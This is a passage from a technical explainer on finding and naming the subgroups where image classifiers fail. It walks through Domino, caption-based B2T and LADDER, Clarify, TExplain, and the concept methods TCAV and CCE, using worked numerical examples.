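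Domino fits 25 clusters and returns the ones where labels and predictions differ most. For example, if 90% of a cluster's images are waterbirds but the classifier predicts "waterbird" for 30%, the difference is |0.3 − 0.9| + |0.7 − 0.1| = 1.2, compared with 0 for a cluster without errors.

The third step describes each slice. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average embedding of its most common class, and returns the phrase whose CLIP embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for "bird" and one for "forest", and the slice averages (0.9, 0.8). Without the subtraction, the phrase "bird" at (1, 0) would score 0.9 and "forest" at (0, 1) would score 0.8, so the description would be "bird". If the whole waterbird class averages (0.9, 0.2), subtracting it leaves (0, 0.6). "Bird" then scores 0 and "forest" scores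 0.6, so the description is "forest".

The phrases come from a list prepared in advance. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of". For chest X-rays, they used text from physicians' reports.

Two well-known alternatives to Domino are GEORGE (2020) and Failure Directions (2022). GEORGE reduces the embeddings to a few dimensions and clusters each class separately, but it doesn't name the clusters. Failure Directions also works in CLIP's space, but it uses linear classifiers where Domino uses a mixture model (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025, *HiBug2*). For each class, it finds the direction that best separates the images the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. This is simpler than choosing a number of clusters, but a class with two unrelated faults, such as forest backgrounds and poor lighting, gets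 only one direction.

### How the settings change the slices

The user chooses the number of clusters and γ, and a small example shows how much the resulting clusters depend on these choices. The example has 40 photographs of waterbirds, ten of each kind below, each with a position in a two-dimensional embedding. The classifier gets every bird on water right and every bird in a forest wrong.

| Photographs | Position | Correct |
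|---|---|---|
| 10 close-ups on water | (0, 0) | 10 |
| 10 close-ups in forest | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 10 distant birds on water | (4, 0) | 10 |
| 10 distant birds in forest | (4, 2) | 0 |

Close-ups and distant birds are 4 apart, while water and forest are 2 apart, so the embedding separates the photographs more by how close the bird is than by background. We keep the arithmetic simple by giving every cluster a fixed spread of 1 and putting each photograph wholly in one cluster. Apart from constants, the negative log-likelihood is then half the sum of squared distances from the cluster centres, plus γ times the negative log-likelihood of the predictions, and lower totals are better.

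| Two clusters | Cost of distances | Cost of predictions | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups / distant birds | 20 | 27.7γ | 47.7 | 297.3 |
| Water / forest | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

With γ = 1, the model separates close-ups from distant birds. Both clusters have 50% accuracy, the same as the whole set, so you would conclude that there is no slice to find. With γ = 10, the model separates water from forest and finds the slice, where the classifier's accuracy is 0%. The switch happens at about γ = 2.2.

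With four clusters, the fault shows up at either setting, because each kind of photograph gets its own cluster. But it shows up twice, once for close-ups in forests and once for distant birds in forests, and you have to notice that both are the same problem. With 25 clusters, there could be many such duplicates.

A high γ can also group unrelated errors. Suppose the classifier gets one close-up gull on water wrong for some other reason, perhaps because the image is mislabeled. At γ = 10, leaving it with the other birds on water would add about 40 to the prediction penalty, while moving it to the forest cluster would add only about 2 to the distance penalty. The gull therefore joins the forest birds. If enough misclassified images move this way, the cluster becomes just a list of errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier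 does well on them.

### How often Domino finds a planted slice

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on classifiers with known faults. Starting from datasets with detailed labels, they chose a class and a subgroup, and altered the training data so that a classifier would probably fail on the subgroup. They made the subgroup rare, correlated another feature with the class, or gave the subgroup wrong labels. They kept a case if the trained classifier did at least 10 points worse on the subgroup, and then checked whether Domino could find the subgroup without the subgroup labels.

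This produced 1,235 test cases: 984 with natural images from CelebA and ImageNet, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. More than half (706) involved a correlation, the same kind of fault as in Waterbirds.

Domino recovered the planted slice in 36% of cases. This may understate how often it finds real faults, because a trained classifier can have faults other than the planted one, and finding one of those counted as a miss. Still, if Domino finds nothing, that is poor evidence that a classifier is sound.

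For natural images, the top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 34.7% of rare slices, 41.0% of correlation slices and 39.0% of slices with wrong labels. The paper's headline figure of 35% seems to match only the first of these. The name was among the top ten phrases about half the time, so the lower-ranked phrases are worth reading too.

For correlations in natural images, a baseline that made one group for each combination of true and predicted label, without clustering, did better than the mixture model. This makes sense for Waterbirds, where most missed waterbirds are on land, so the list of missed waterbirds is already close to the slice. Clustering should help more when a class has several faults or a rare one.

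With trained classifiers on natural images, using CLIP embeddings instead of the classifier's own raised the precision of finding planted slices by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a feature has to represent it in its own embeddings. But the CLIP clusters reflect similarities between failing images in CLIP's embeddings, which may not be what the classifier responds to.

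### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A slice is only useful if someone can turn it into a correct statement about the classifier. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could do this, using 15 computer science students and a ResNet-18 trained to detect objects in everyday photographs. They used five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and planted no faults.

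The participants saw 60 slices, of which 20 came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of missed objects. PlaneSpot clusters the model's embeddings together with its confidence. For each slice, three people who did not know its source looked at the top 20 images and wrote down which kind of photograph the model did badly on.

Johnson and colleagues then looked for other photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to test.

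| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images matching the description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random missed objects | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant, and about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were still wrong. PlaneSpot's slices fitted their descriptions as well as Domino's did, but half of the descriptions of PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

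Descriptions that fitted nearly all the images in a slice were no more likely to be correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

This is probably because these methods pick out errors. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of giraffes with zebras, and the model detects the giraffe in 450 of them. A clustering method can group 20 of the 50 misses into a coherent slice, and anyone who sees it will describe it as "giraffes with zebras". But the model has 90% accuracy on such photographs, which may be better than its average.

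The remedy is to count the correctly classified images too. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, defines an error attribute as one where, within a class, the error rate is much higher for images that have it than for images that don't. For a suspected forest slice, you would compare the error rate of all waterbirds in forests with that of all other waterbirds.

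The study was small, and its accuracy estimates are approximate because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching photographs, and CLIP tends to retrieve easy ones. The model detected broccoli in 88% of CLIP's top 100 broccoli photographs but in 58% of all photographs with broccoli. Johnson and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each group with another sample retrieved by CLIP, and the ranking of the three sources stayed the same under other checks.

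### Why a coherent cluster may have no clear name

The three people who saw the same Domino or PlaneSpot slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. One slice was easy, and everybody wrote some version of "broccoli on pizza". But the images in a cluster usually share more than one feature. Images of waterbirds in front of bamboo share the bamboo, the color green, vertical lines and perhaps shade. Looking at more images from the same cluster won't show which of these causes the classifier's errors.

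The images in some clusters also have no single feature in common. Distance in CLIP's space combines content, colour, pose and style, so two images can be close because they are fairly similar in all of these. Chen and colleagues call such spaces "entangled" and say this is why it is hard to cluster images by the attributes that matter for a task. In other clusters, the images share a definite feature that there is no word for. The padding in the aeroplane photographs, for example, took a sentence to explain, and no list of common words contains a term for it.

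Domino's naming step can hide these problems because it always returns the closest match on its list of phrases, even if none of them fits. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of what automatic slice descriptions can look like. A wrong phrase that sounds plausible is more dangerous than obvious nonsense like this.

### Naming first, slicing second

HiBug2 instead names groups of images before measuring accuracy on them. A GPT model first proposes attributes that might matter for the task, such as object pose, background clutter or image sharpness, and lists possible tags for each. It then tags every image. A slice is the set of all images with a certain combination of tags, which serves as its name. The accuracy covers the successes in the slice as well as the failures, which avoids the problem with the giraffes and zebras.

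Trying every combination of attributes is slow because there are so many. HiBug2 builds combinations one attribute at a time and drops any with fewer than 10 images, since adding another attribute can't make a group larger. For slices with four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as trying every combination.

Chen and colleagues tested it on five kinds of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears. They counted a combination of three tags as an error slice if the classifier's accuracy on images with those tags was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy, and found 1,086 error slices for a ResNet-18. One was white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the network confuses with polar bears.

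That description is excellent, but 1,086 descriptions are too many to read, and some will be flukes. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy on about one in twenty random groups of ten images will be more than 20 points lower by chance, and HiBug2 checks many groups. It makes sense to start with the larger slices and confirm them on new images.

The slices did help improve the classifier. Adding 500 training images from the worst slices raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. However, adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from having more data.

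HiBug2 is also convenient during training because its tags and combinations depend only on the dataset. You can compute them once and then measure each checkpoint's accuracy on the same named slices. Domino can also reuse its CLIP embeddings, but it has to fit new clusters for each checkpoint, and these may not correspond from one checkpoint to the next.

GPT's tags and CLIP's embeddings come from outside the classifier, so some newer methods try to use the classifier's own embeddings. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER maps these embeddings into a space shared with text. For each class, it takes the difference between the average embeddings of the correctly classified and misclassified images, then retrieves sentences that match this difference. The images that lack the attributes in those sentences become the candidate slice.

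*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier built to be explainable, which first predicts concepts, such as whether a skin lesion is asymmetric, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The method selects the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions, clusters the misclassified images by the classifier's scores for those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts that most determine which images belong to it. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovers known biases better than earlier methods.

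The names then refer to something the classifier uses, but the method works only for classifiers of this design. It could also miss the underlying cause of a failure. If a bird classifier had learned to infer "webbed feet" from water, CB-SLICE would probably name the slice after the feet rather than the water.

*GH-ESD* (2025), which is for tasks such as object detection, scores how well each case matches a stated hypothesis instead of placing it inside or outside a slice. It accepts the hypothesis only if errors become steadily more common as the match improves. For "waterbirds in forests", this would mean checking that the classifier does worse on waterbirds with a few trees than on those with none, and worse still on those in a full forest.

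## Using captions to put the failures into words

Caption methods start with words, whereas Domino groups images first and then looks for a phrase that fits each group. A captioner is a network that produces a sentence describing a photograph, such as "a duck standing in a bamboo forest". If "forest" keeps appearing in the captions of waterbirds the classifier missed, the forest may be what those images have in common, and the word names it without your having to interpret a cluster.

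### Bias-to-Text, step by step

Bias-to-Text (B2T), the method of Kim and colleagues, explains one class at a time. For "waterbird", the procedure is:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images and separate the waterbirds it got right from those it missed.
2. Caption the missed waterbirds.
3. Join the captions into one text and extract keywords from it.
4. Score each keyword by how much better it fits the missed waterbirds than the correctly classified ones.

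For the third step, B2T uses YAKE, a program that ranks the words and short phrases of a text by simple statistics, such as how often a word occurs and how varied its neighbours are. YAKE needs no training and no list of permitted words, so any word the captioner produces can become a keyword. But its ranking doesn't take the classifier into account. Nearly every caption of a waterbird mentions a bird, so "bird" will rank high even though it doesn't help explain the classifier's failures.

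The fourth step deals with this. Let W be the missed images, C the correctly classified ones, and sim(a, x) the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of keyword a and image x. The CLIP score is

s(a) = (1/|W|) Σ_{x∈W} sim(a, x) − (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} sim(a, x)

The invented similarities below are for three missed waterbirds and three correct ones:

| Word | Missed | Average | Correct | Average | Difference |
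|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forest | 0.27, 0.25, 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| bird | 0.28, 0.26, 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27, 0.28, 0.26 | 0.27 | 0 |
| water | 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

"Bird" fits the images best, but it fits both groups equally well, so its score is zero. "Forest" gets a positive score. "Water" has the largest difference, in the opposite direction, but B2T takes its keywords only from the captions of missed images, so it would probably never score "water".

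Kim and colleagues report much larger scores than these, such as 2.85 and 7.01. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so a difference between two averages can't exceed 2. They must have multiplied the differences by a factor they don't give. It is probably 100, since CLIP multiplies its similarities by about that much when it classifies images. On that scale, "forest" in the table would score 3. Scores you compute yourself are comparable with published ones only if both use the same scale.

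### What the keywords revealed

For missed waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored close to 0, as you would hope on a dataset where bamboo backgrounds are known to cause errors. Kim and colleagues also compared the scores with subgroup AUROC, where 0.5 is chance level and lower values mean that the classifier does worse on images that fit the keyword. "Bamboo" had an AUROC of 0.29. Across keywords, the correlation between the CLIP score and the AUROC was −0.95, so high scores did go with poor performance. However, both numbers come from the same errors, so their agreement can't show that the bamboo caused the errors.

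The findings on ImageNet are more interesting because nobody planted the biases. Among ants that the classifier labelled as bees, a leading keyword was "flower". The classifier appears to have mislabelled ants sitting on flowers because it had learned to treat flowers as evidence of a bee. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias-to-Text* (2023), reports a link between "player" (as in sports) and the class "female" in a collection of face photographs.

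*Revisiting B2T* (El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues, 2025) independently repeated the B2T experiments and confirmed that the method can extract keywords from the captions of misclassified images and identify whether a word represents a bias.

### Which class the keyword belongs to

A B2T keyword describes what the missed images have in common rather than what the classifier associates with the class, as in the earlier example of the CelebA keyword "man" (score 1.06).

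Pairing each keyword with the class that the classifier wrongly predicted helps to describe what the classifier has learned. The classifier associates "man" with "not blond", "bamboo" with "landbird" and "flower" with "bee".

This reading also gives you a rough way to tell a shortcut from a merely difficult image. Kim and colleagues also applied B2T to ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-C, which contains photographs degraded by effects such as fog. B2T can usefully name the drawing style or the fog, but a classifier may fail on a foggy photograph simply because the fog obscures the object. If nearly all the missed ants on flowers are classified as bees, the flower is probably a shortcut, whereas if the missed animals in fog are spread across forty different classes, the fog is probably just making them hard to see.

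Wrong labels can also produce keywords. For example, "bee" may get a high score for the class "fly" because of the ImageNet bees labelled "fly". Kim and colleagues presented finding labelling errors as a further use of B2T. El Kayouhi and colleagues rejected that claim because the method found no relevant labelling errors when they tried it.

### Does the choice of captioner matter?

Kim and colleagues mainly used ClipCap, but they also tried other captioners. Captioning took between 0.13 and 1.90 seconds per image, depending on the captioner. For 10,000 missed images, that is about 22 minutes at the fastest and more than five hours at the slowest. Some keywords came up with every captioner, and these deserve more trust than keywords that only one produces.

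Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, compared four captioners within a related method of their own. They used the biases found with each one to repair a classifier, then measured its worst-group accuracy:

| Captioner | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o, a general language model that also accepts images, did best on both datasets, but the older captioners scored within three points of it. Forests and men are obvious things to mention in a description, so the choice of captioner probably matters more in general than it did on these two datasets.

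A captioner can be biased too. It might put "beach" into the caption of any long-billed bird because its training images mostly showed such birds on beaches. The earlier version of the B2T paper gives this as a reason for using the CLIP score. A wrong keyword should score low because it doesn't fit the misclassified images better than the others. This works only if CLIP doesn't make the same mistake. ClipCap generates captions from CLIP embeddings, so a detail that CLIP fails to represent will be missing from both the captions and the scores. The CLIP score is a better check on the captions when they come from a captioner unrelated to CLIP.

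Kim and colleagues also tried replacing CLIP as the scoring model. Similarities span different ranges in different models, so you can compare how two models rank keywords but not the scores they give. Small differences in score mean little even with one model, since the paper gives the score of "man" as 1.06 in one place and 1.22 in another.

### When the captions leave out the cause

Like every method that starts from errors, B2T needs counterexamples in the held-out data. If that data has no waterbirds on land, the captions of misclassified waterbirds can't mention a forest, however good the captioner is.

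Captions can also leave out the cause even when it is visible in the images. Captioners learn from sentences that people attach to photographs, and these usually mention the main objects and the setting. Few people would mention a small copyright notice at the bottom of a horse picture, so B2T might well have missed the tag that SpRAy found. The CLIP score wouldn't help, because it only filters keywords already taken from the captions.

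The problem is worse for medical and satellite images. A captioner trained on web photographs may produce nearly the same sentence for every chest X-ray, without mentioning the tube or fluid level that affected the prediction. CLIP was also trained on few such images, so its score might be meaningless even for a correct keyword from a specialist.

### Keywords that rest on one photograph

The most detailed criticism of B2T's keywords comes from Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Clarify*. Clarify is a system in which people, instead of a captioner, describe what the classifier gets wrong. Lee and colleagues had already used it to find 31 ImageNet classes with a group of images on which a classifier did badly, and they ran B2T on the same classes. These are some of the keywords:

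| Class | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy on images with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | street lamp | 3.32 | 0% (1 image) |
| Spotlight | light | 1.51 | 81.8% (22 images) |
| Bighorn | goat | 1.39 | 5.9% (17 images) |
| Academic gown | person | 0.51 | 25.0% (24 images) |
| Loupe | magnifying glass | −6.19 | 71.4% (7 images) |

"Street lamp" had the highest score of any keyword for spotlights, but it appeared in the caption of only one photograph. B2T takes its keywords from the captions of misclassified images, so a keyword found in only one caption, as this one was, will always have an accuracy of 0%.

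The CLIP score is more informative because it compares the keyword with every image in the class, including those whose captions don't contain it. But when there are few errors, a single image can still produce a high score. Suppose the classifier misses ten spotlights. Nine have a similarity of 0.20 to "street lamp", which is also the average for the correctly classified spotlights, and the tenth has 0.33. The average for the missed images is then 0.213, and the score, which is the difference between the two averages multiplied by 100, is 1.3. That is higher than the 1.06 for "man" on CelebA, where the keyword describes a real fault.

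"Goat", which appeared in 17 captions, has a different weakness. It is nearly a synonym for the class, so it doesn't tell you which bighorns the classifier misses. Its low accuracy doesn't tell you either, because the classifier did badly on bighorns with almost any of the listed keywords, including "herd" (14.3%) and "species" (28.6%). A keyword's accuracy should be reported alongside the accuracy for the whole class.

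The phrase from Clarify was never B2T's top keyword, and it was among the top ten in only 5 of the 31 classes. Lee and colleagues also split the images of each class by how well they matched a phrase. On the part where the classifier did worse, its accuracy averaged 21.1% when the split used the phrases from Clarify and 45.2% when it used B2T's top keywords.

The comparison favours Clarify because Lee and colleagues chose classes where they had already used it to find a failure, and because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, which leaves B2T with few errors to work from. Still, anyone who runs B2T on a class with a dozen errors will face the same problem. It is sensible to ignore keywords that occur in fewer than, say, five captions, and to test the rest on new photographs.

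### Letting people write the description

In Clarify, a person sees the correctly classified images of one class on the left and the missed ones on the right, and completes a sentence about what the classifier is often wrong on. CLIP then measures how well each image fits the phrase. If A is the best accuracy you can get by predicting "missed" for every image above some similarity threshold, with missed and correct images counting equally, the phrase's error score is

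E = 2 × (A − 0.5)

If a threshold for "forest" catches 80% of the missed waterbirds and wrongly includes 10% of the correct ones, A is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85 and the error score E is 0.70. A useless phrase scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1, which makes E easier to interpret than a CLIP score of 2.85. With very few errors, E can be high by luck because the threshold is chosen to maximize it.

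People can use the score to revise their wording. If "red" scores badly because CLIP doesn't pick out the right images, they can try "red square" instead. If CLIP picks out the right images and the score is still low, the idea was probably wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested this with 26 people who had some programming experience but didn't necessarily know machine learning. The participants took 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. For waterbirds many typed "forest" or "trees", and for blond hair many typed "men". Some also noticed that the classifier missed people with dirty-blond or bleached hair, which was not a known fault of classifiers trained on CelebA. Other answers were too general or just named the class, such as "birds", and some people found only large, obvious objects.

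When Lee and colleagues retrained the classifier with each person's best phrase, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 63.4% after ordinary training, and 83.7% on CelebA, compared with 31.1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best phrase was the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and identifying it requires group labels.

The contrast with B2T is also smaller than it first looks. For the ImageNet study, Lee and colleagues captioned the images, extracted up to 50 keywords per class, and used them to choose 100 classes to inspect. The researchers did the annotating themselves, with the ten best candidate keywords as a starting point. They found, for example, that the classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car. They conclude that keywords are useful as suggestions for a person, which seems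 right to me.

### From keywords to sentences

A single keyword can't describe every fault. Ghosh and colleagues constructed a dataset in which one class always has a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the other class has boxes in random positions. A classifier trained on these images did badly on the first class when its boxes were arranged differently. The keywords "yellow", "red" and "box" are all correct, but none of them gives the order of the boxes, which is the shortcut the classifier learned.

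LADDER works with whole sentences and passes them to a large language model. It finds the sentences with the difference between average embeddings described earlier. With π(x) for the embedding of image x after its conversion into CLIP's space, this is

Δ = average of π(x) over correct images − average of π(x) over missed images

LADDER retrieves the 200 sentences closest to Δ from a collection of captions, or 100 for medical images. The language model then generates hypotheses about what the classifier relies on, with a few test sentences for each. To test whether the classifier relies on the ocean, for example, LADDER averages the embeddings of that hypothesis's test sentences and finds the images of the class that match the average poorly. If the error rate on those images is at least 10 percentage points above the rate for the whole class, LADDER counts them as an error slice.

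LADDER subtracts in the opposite direction from B2T. In the table of invented similarities, LADDER would pick "water", which fits the correctly classified waterbirds, while B2T would pick "forest". The sentences LADDER retrieves for real waterbirds describe gulls on docks and ducks in the ocean, and those for landbirds include "a cardinal bird in a bamboo forest". You can therefore read LADDER's phrases directly as what the classifier associates with the class.

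The language model is most useful when the sentences are technical. In chest X-rays with a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), LADDER found that a classifier was right for about 98% of patients with a chest tube and 31% of those without. Doctors insert the tube to treat the condition, so the classifier had a serious fault: it missed most of the patients who had not yet had this treatment.

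To describe failures on chest X-rays, LADDER searched radiologists' reports instead of using a general captioner. The reports came from a different collection than the X-rays. They don't have to describe the same images, because LADDER only needs sentences that match the difference between two groups of images. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the retrieved sentences with descriptions generated by the chest X-ray models RaDialog and CheXagent, the results got worse. On everyday photographs, descriptions from the general model LLaVA did about as well as retrieved captions. Ghosh and colleagues didn't try generated descriptions for mammograms because they considered the available models too weak. For debugging a medical classifier, existing reports are probably a better source of words than a captioner.

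The same approach can find causes that aren't visible in a photograph. Ghosh and colleagues used the language model to generate hypotheses from the records that accompany mammograms, such as the patient's age and the settings in the image file. They then checked these hypotheses against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness. The language model cost about $28 in total.

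Some of LADDER's hypotheses are harder to judge. A Waterbirds classifier was right for 97.3% of waterbirds that matched "flying" and 68.6% of those that didn't. Birds with open wings may be easier to recognise, or the "flying" group may partly be a group of birds over water, since sentences about flying waterbirds often mention the sea. The test is also partly circular, because Δ already points from the missed images towards the correct ones, so images that match it poorly will tend to be errors whatever name the language model gives it. Checking the hypothesis on new images sorted by hand avoids both problems.

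Ghosh and colleagues found that LADDER repeatedly produced "ocean" and "bamboo forest" for classifiers with different architectures and pretraining. They take this as a sign that the classifiers learn similar biases, which is likely with ordinary training on Waterbirds. But the same phrases would also appear if LADDER mostly reflected the contents of the dataset. A stronger check is to run LADDER on a classifier trained to ignore the background, where those phrases should disappear.

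They also list dependence on captions as a limitation, along with the biases of CLIP and the language models. The hypotheses are generated without human input, but they want experts, such as doctors, to check these hypotheses before anyone changes the classifier. This check is necessary because a language model can turn almost any list of sentences into a reasonable-sounding theory.

### Captioning what the classifier represents

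B2T captions the photograph, so the captions would be the same for any classifier that misclassified the same images. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) instead generates sentences from the classifier's embedding of the image. A small network, the translator, converts that embedding into a form that a language model can use. Only the translator is trained, on 14 million captioned images.

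For each image, TExplain then produces 1,000 sentences and keeps the most frequent words. Pooling these words across all the images of a class gives an explanation for the class. The method doesn't need misclassified images, so it could in principle reveal the classifier's reliance on backgrounds even when every waterbird in your data is on water.

On a dataset with nine broad ImageNet categories, TExplain's most frequent word for the category "fish" was "water", ahead of "fish". For birds, "tree" and "branch" were prominent. When Taghanaki and colleagues covered the bird in a photograph with a piece of the background, the classifier still predicted a kind of bird. In some images of steam locomotives, the prediction also stayed the same after they hid the locomotive, and TExplain produced "smoke", "train" and "track".

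These examples are the best evidence for the method, because hiding the object tests the classifier directly. The other tests are weaker, because a program that described the photograph well without using the classifier would also pass them. In those tests, people confirmed that the words matched the image, and the words were similar to those of an ordinary captioner (average cosine similarity 0.845).

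The translator can also introduce errors. It learns from human captions, where fish and water usually occur together, so it could add "water" when the embedding represents only a fish. Taghanaki and colleagues argue that keeping only frequent words reduces such errors. This helps against random errors, but a systematic error from the translator or the language model would appear in most of the 1,000 sentences, so the filter would keep it. Even if the embedding represents water, the classifier's final layer may not use that information for this class.

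### Proposing biases before seeing any errors

*Classifier-to-Bias* (2025) needs no labelled images for the task. It starts with the classifier and a description of its task, and combines a large language model with a system that retrieves images matching a text. For Waterbirds, the language model might list the background as a possible influence. You could then search for photographs of waterbirds in forests and see how the classifier labels them, even if your own data contained no such photographs.

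This deals with the shortage of errors that limits B2T, but the test images are less reliable. A search for "waterbird in a forest" can return a landbird, and the classifier's correct answer would then be counted as an error. The supplement to *Classifier to Bias* (2025) describes versions that search only within an existing dataset, or only among images that have the right class label. Using the label makes the class certain, but the method still relies on CLIP to detect whether the picture shows a forest.

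The language model's suggestions also depend on what is plausible given a description of the task. Backgrounds and gender are obvious candidates. But the blue padding that the aeroplane classifier relied on came from one team's way of making photographs square, so a language model would be unlikely to suggest it.

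## Using concepts to ask what would change a prediction

Classifier-to-Bias tests a suspected feature by finding photographs that show it. Concept methods run a similar test inside the network. They find a direction in the embedding space that stands for a feature such as "forest", and calculate how the class score changes when an image's embedding moves in that direction. You can then test how forests affect the score even if none of your photographs shows a waterbird in one.

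### Learning a concept from example images

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls such a direction a concept activation vector (CAV). To get one for "forest", you collect photographs of forests and a set of random photographs, and run both through the classifier up to a chosen layer. You then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the forest embeddings.

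The examples don't have to come from the training data, and the classifier doesn't change. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

The vector represents whatever separates your two sets of images, which may not be the concept you intended. If most of your forest photographs contain woodpeckers, the vector will partly represent "woodpecker", and moving along it will raise the "landbird" score. Photographs of forests without birds are safer. You can also check the vector by sorting other images by their similarity to it and looking at the extremes. When Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, so the vector probably largely reflected suits.

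### From a direction to a class score

Testing with CAVs (TCAV) turns the direction into a number for a whole class. Let f(x) be the embedding of image x at the chosen layer, h_k the function that computes the score of class k from it, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the slope along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this slope is positive:

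TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the CAV for "forest" is (0.6, 0.8), and you have four landbirds:

| Landbird | Gradient of the "landbird" score | Slope along "forest" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.94 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.4) | 0.14 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.5) | −0.28 |

Three of the four slopes are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The first landbird counts no more than the third, although its slope is almost seven times as steep. A high TCAV score therefore means that the concept shifts the prediction in the same direction for most images, regardless of how large the shifts are.

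The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In many networks, the last layer computes the class scores as a weighted sum of the embedding. The gradient just before that layer is the same for every image, so the TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. Scores in between are possible only at earlier layers.

Even a random set of images produces a CAV with a TCAV score. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, each time against different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an ImageNet network, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" in zebras. But with 500 runs, a small effect can easily pass. For example, if the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

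The same paper tests TCAV on networks for which the correct explanation was roughly known. The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The networks had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but for cucumbers this varied by network. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

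TCAV also found associations that nobody had deliberately introduced, such as a link between the concept "female" and the class "apron" in a standard ImageNet network. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a rather high TCAV score for grade 1. This was consistent with the network's errors, since it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor consulted for the study wanted the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

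TCAV's result is in words and applies to a whole class, and you can compute it for any checkpoint. DISC, for example, uses concepts while a model trains. But you have to think of the concept first, and TCAV doesn't show which errors the concept explains.

### Correcting one mistake with CCE

Conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE) identify which concepts you would have to add to or remove from a misclassified image's embedding to get the right prediction (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022, *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*).

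The first step is to build a concept bank. One such bank started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, a linear classifier used 100 images with the concept and 100 without it to learn a CAV in the layer before the class scores. Concepts that the classifier couldn't recognise in at least 70% of held-out examples were dropped, which left 168.

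For a misclassified image x with correct class y, CCE then looks for a list of weights w, one per concept, that minimises

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ_i w_i c̃_i)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

b(x) is the embedding and t is the rest of the network. L is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The vector c̃_i is the CAV of concept i, scaled so that a weight of 1 adds as much of the concept as the strongest example contains. The first penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, makes most weights exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. The second penalty is the length of the weight vector. Abid and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

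Limits on the weights also keep the changes realistic by preventing CCE from adding a concept the image already has or removing one it lacks. Let m be the image's signed distance from the concept's boundary, and let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest such distances among the examples. The upper limit for an absent concept is (d_max − m)/d_max. By the same reasoning, the lower limit for a concept that is present is (d_min − m)/d_max. The paper prints d_min as the denominator of the lower limit, which would give it the wrong sign if d_min is negative, so this line is worth checking when implementing CCE.

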